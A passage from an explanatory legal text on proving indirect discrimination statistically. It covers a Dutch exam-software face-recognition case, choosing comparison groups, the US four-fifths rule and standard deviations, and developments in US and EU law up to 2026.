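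In a Dutch case, a student complained that the face recognition in her university's exam software often failed to detect her, apparently because of her dark skin. Weerts and colleagues report that in 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found a presumption of indirect discrimination, based on her difficulties and on studies of how such software performs on darker faces. The university then had to prove that it hadn't discriminated. In 2023 the institute accepted the university's evidence that the software had not put her at a disadvantage.

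### Why judges keep the choice

Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law doesn't allow the whole test for discrimination to be automated, because it leaves the most important inputs to judges. A computer can calculate standard deviations or compare rejection rates, but a judge decides who belongs to the disadvantaged group, who is similar enough for comparison, when to measure the gap and how large it must be. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and regard it as a deliberate feature of the law.

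The choice of the comparison group alone can change the result. Wachter and colleagues ask whether a claim about a job at Amazon should use figures for everyone the advertisement could reach, for the people who applied, or only for the qualified applicants. Suppose that an employer hires 30 men and 10 women:

| Comparison group | Men hired | Women hired | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
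| Local workforce | 30 of 10,000 | 10 of 10,000 | 33% |
| Applicants | 30 of 300 | 10 of 120 | 83% |
| Qualified applicants | 30 of 200 | 10 of 100 | 67% |

No calculation shows which row is right. The local workforce may be relevant if the employer's advertisements discouraged women, as Feryn's statement discouraged immigrants. The applicants may be relevant if the complaint is about how the employer sorted CVs. The last row depends on what counts as qualified, and the employer may have set that standard itself.

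The argument shows only that nobody can automate EU law as it stands. A legislature might still be able to write a more mechanical law, and Wachter and colleagues accept that legal reform could change this. They also see a danger in flexibility, because if the law doesn't specify a measure, the companies that build decision systems can choose whichever one makes them look best.

They therefore propose a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people who lose out with its share of the people who benefit, both overall and among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Every court would see the same figures, which would make cases easier to compare, but judges would still decide what the figures mean. Someone also has to choose the relevant respects, and the promotions example in the previous section showed how much depends on such choices.

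### The case for a fixed threshold

Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. For example, an employer that hires half of its male applicants falls below the threshold if it hires fewer than 40 per cent of its female applicants.

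A fixed threshold lets an employer check a rule before using it and a complainant estimate her chances before paying a lawyer. Two courts with the same figures will also reach the same answer, which seems particularly desirable in a field of law that grew out of treating like cases alike. The EU cases give much less guidance to an employer when 70 per cent of the people affected by its rule are women.

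But a single ratio measures only how large a gap is. A court also needs to know whether chance could explain the gap, which the standard deviation helps to show. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is only 60 per cent of the men's, but this could easily be chance. If it hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 96 per cent, well above four-fifths, but the gap is nearly three standard deviations and unlikely to be chance. The guidelines partly allowed for this by letting agencies consider small numbers and smaller but significant differences.

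The result also depends on whether the court compares success rates or failure rates. In *Seymour-Smith*, women's rate of meeting the condition was 89 per cent of men's, which would pass the four-fifths rule. But 31.1 per cent of women failed to meet it, compared with 22.6 per cent of men, so women were over a third more likely to fail.

A threshold seems most useful for deciding when a defendant has to explain itself. If the threshold is somewhat too strict or too lenient, the explanation can still correct the result. It would be much riskier to treat the same number as proof of discrimination, or a ratio of 81 per cent as proof of its absence.

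### The law in 2026

Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute in the United States, still prohibits indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, but the federal government has withdrawn from enforcing that prohibition. Congress wrote the rule from *Griggs* into the statute in 1991. A complainant has to show that a particular practice has a disparate impact, and the employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The complainant can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. These steps resemble those in *Kalliri*.

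In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In December 2025 the Department of Justice removed such rules from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money. Only Congress can repeal the disparate-impact provision in Title VII, so employees could still sue under it. But they could no longer expect a federal agency to gather the statistics for them, and few individuals can afford a study like Baldus's.

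The EU has moved towards more flexible comparisons, at least for pay. Directive (EU) 2023/970 gave member states until 7 June 2026 to implement its equal pay rules. Under Article 19, a worker may compare herself with someone who worked for the employer at a different time, or with someone at another employer if a single source sets the pay conditions for both. If she can't find a real comparator, she may use other evidence, including statistics or a comparison with how someone else would be treated. Clara could rely on these rules if U paid her less than a man for equal work. To challenge the refusal of tenure, she would still use the 2006 directive. It also lets her compare herself with a hypothetical man, but the tribunal would have to decide how many papers to assume he had published.
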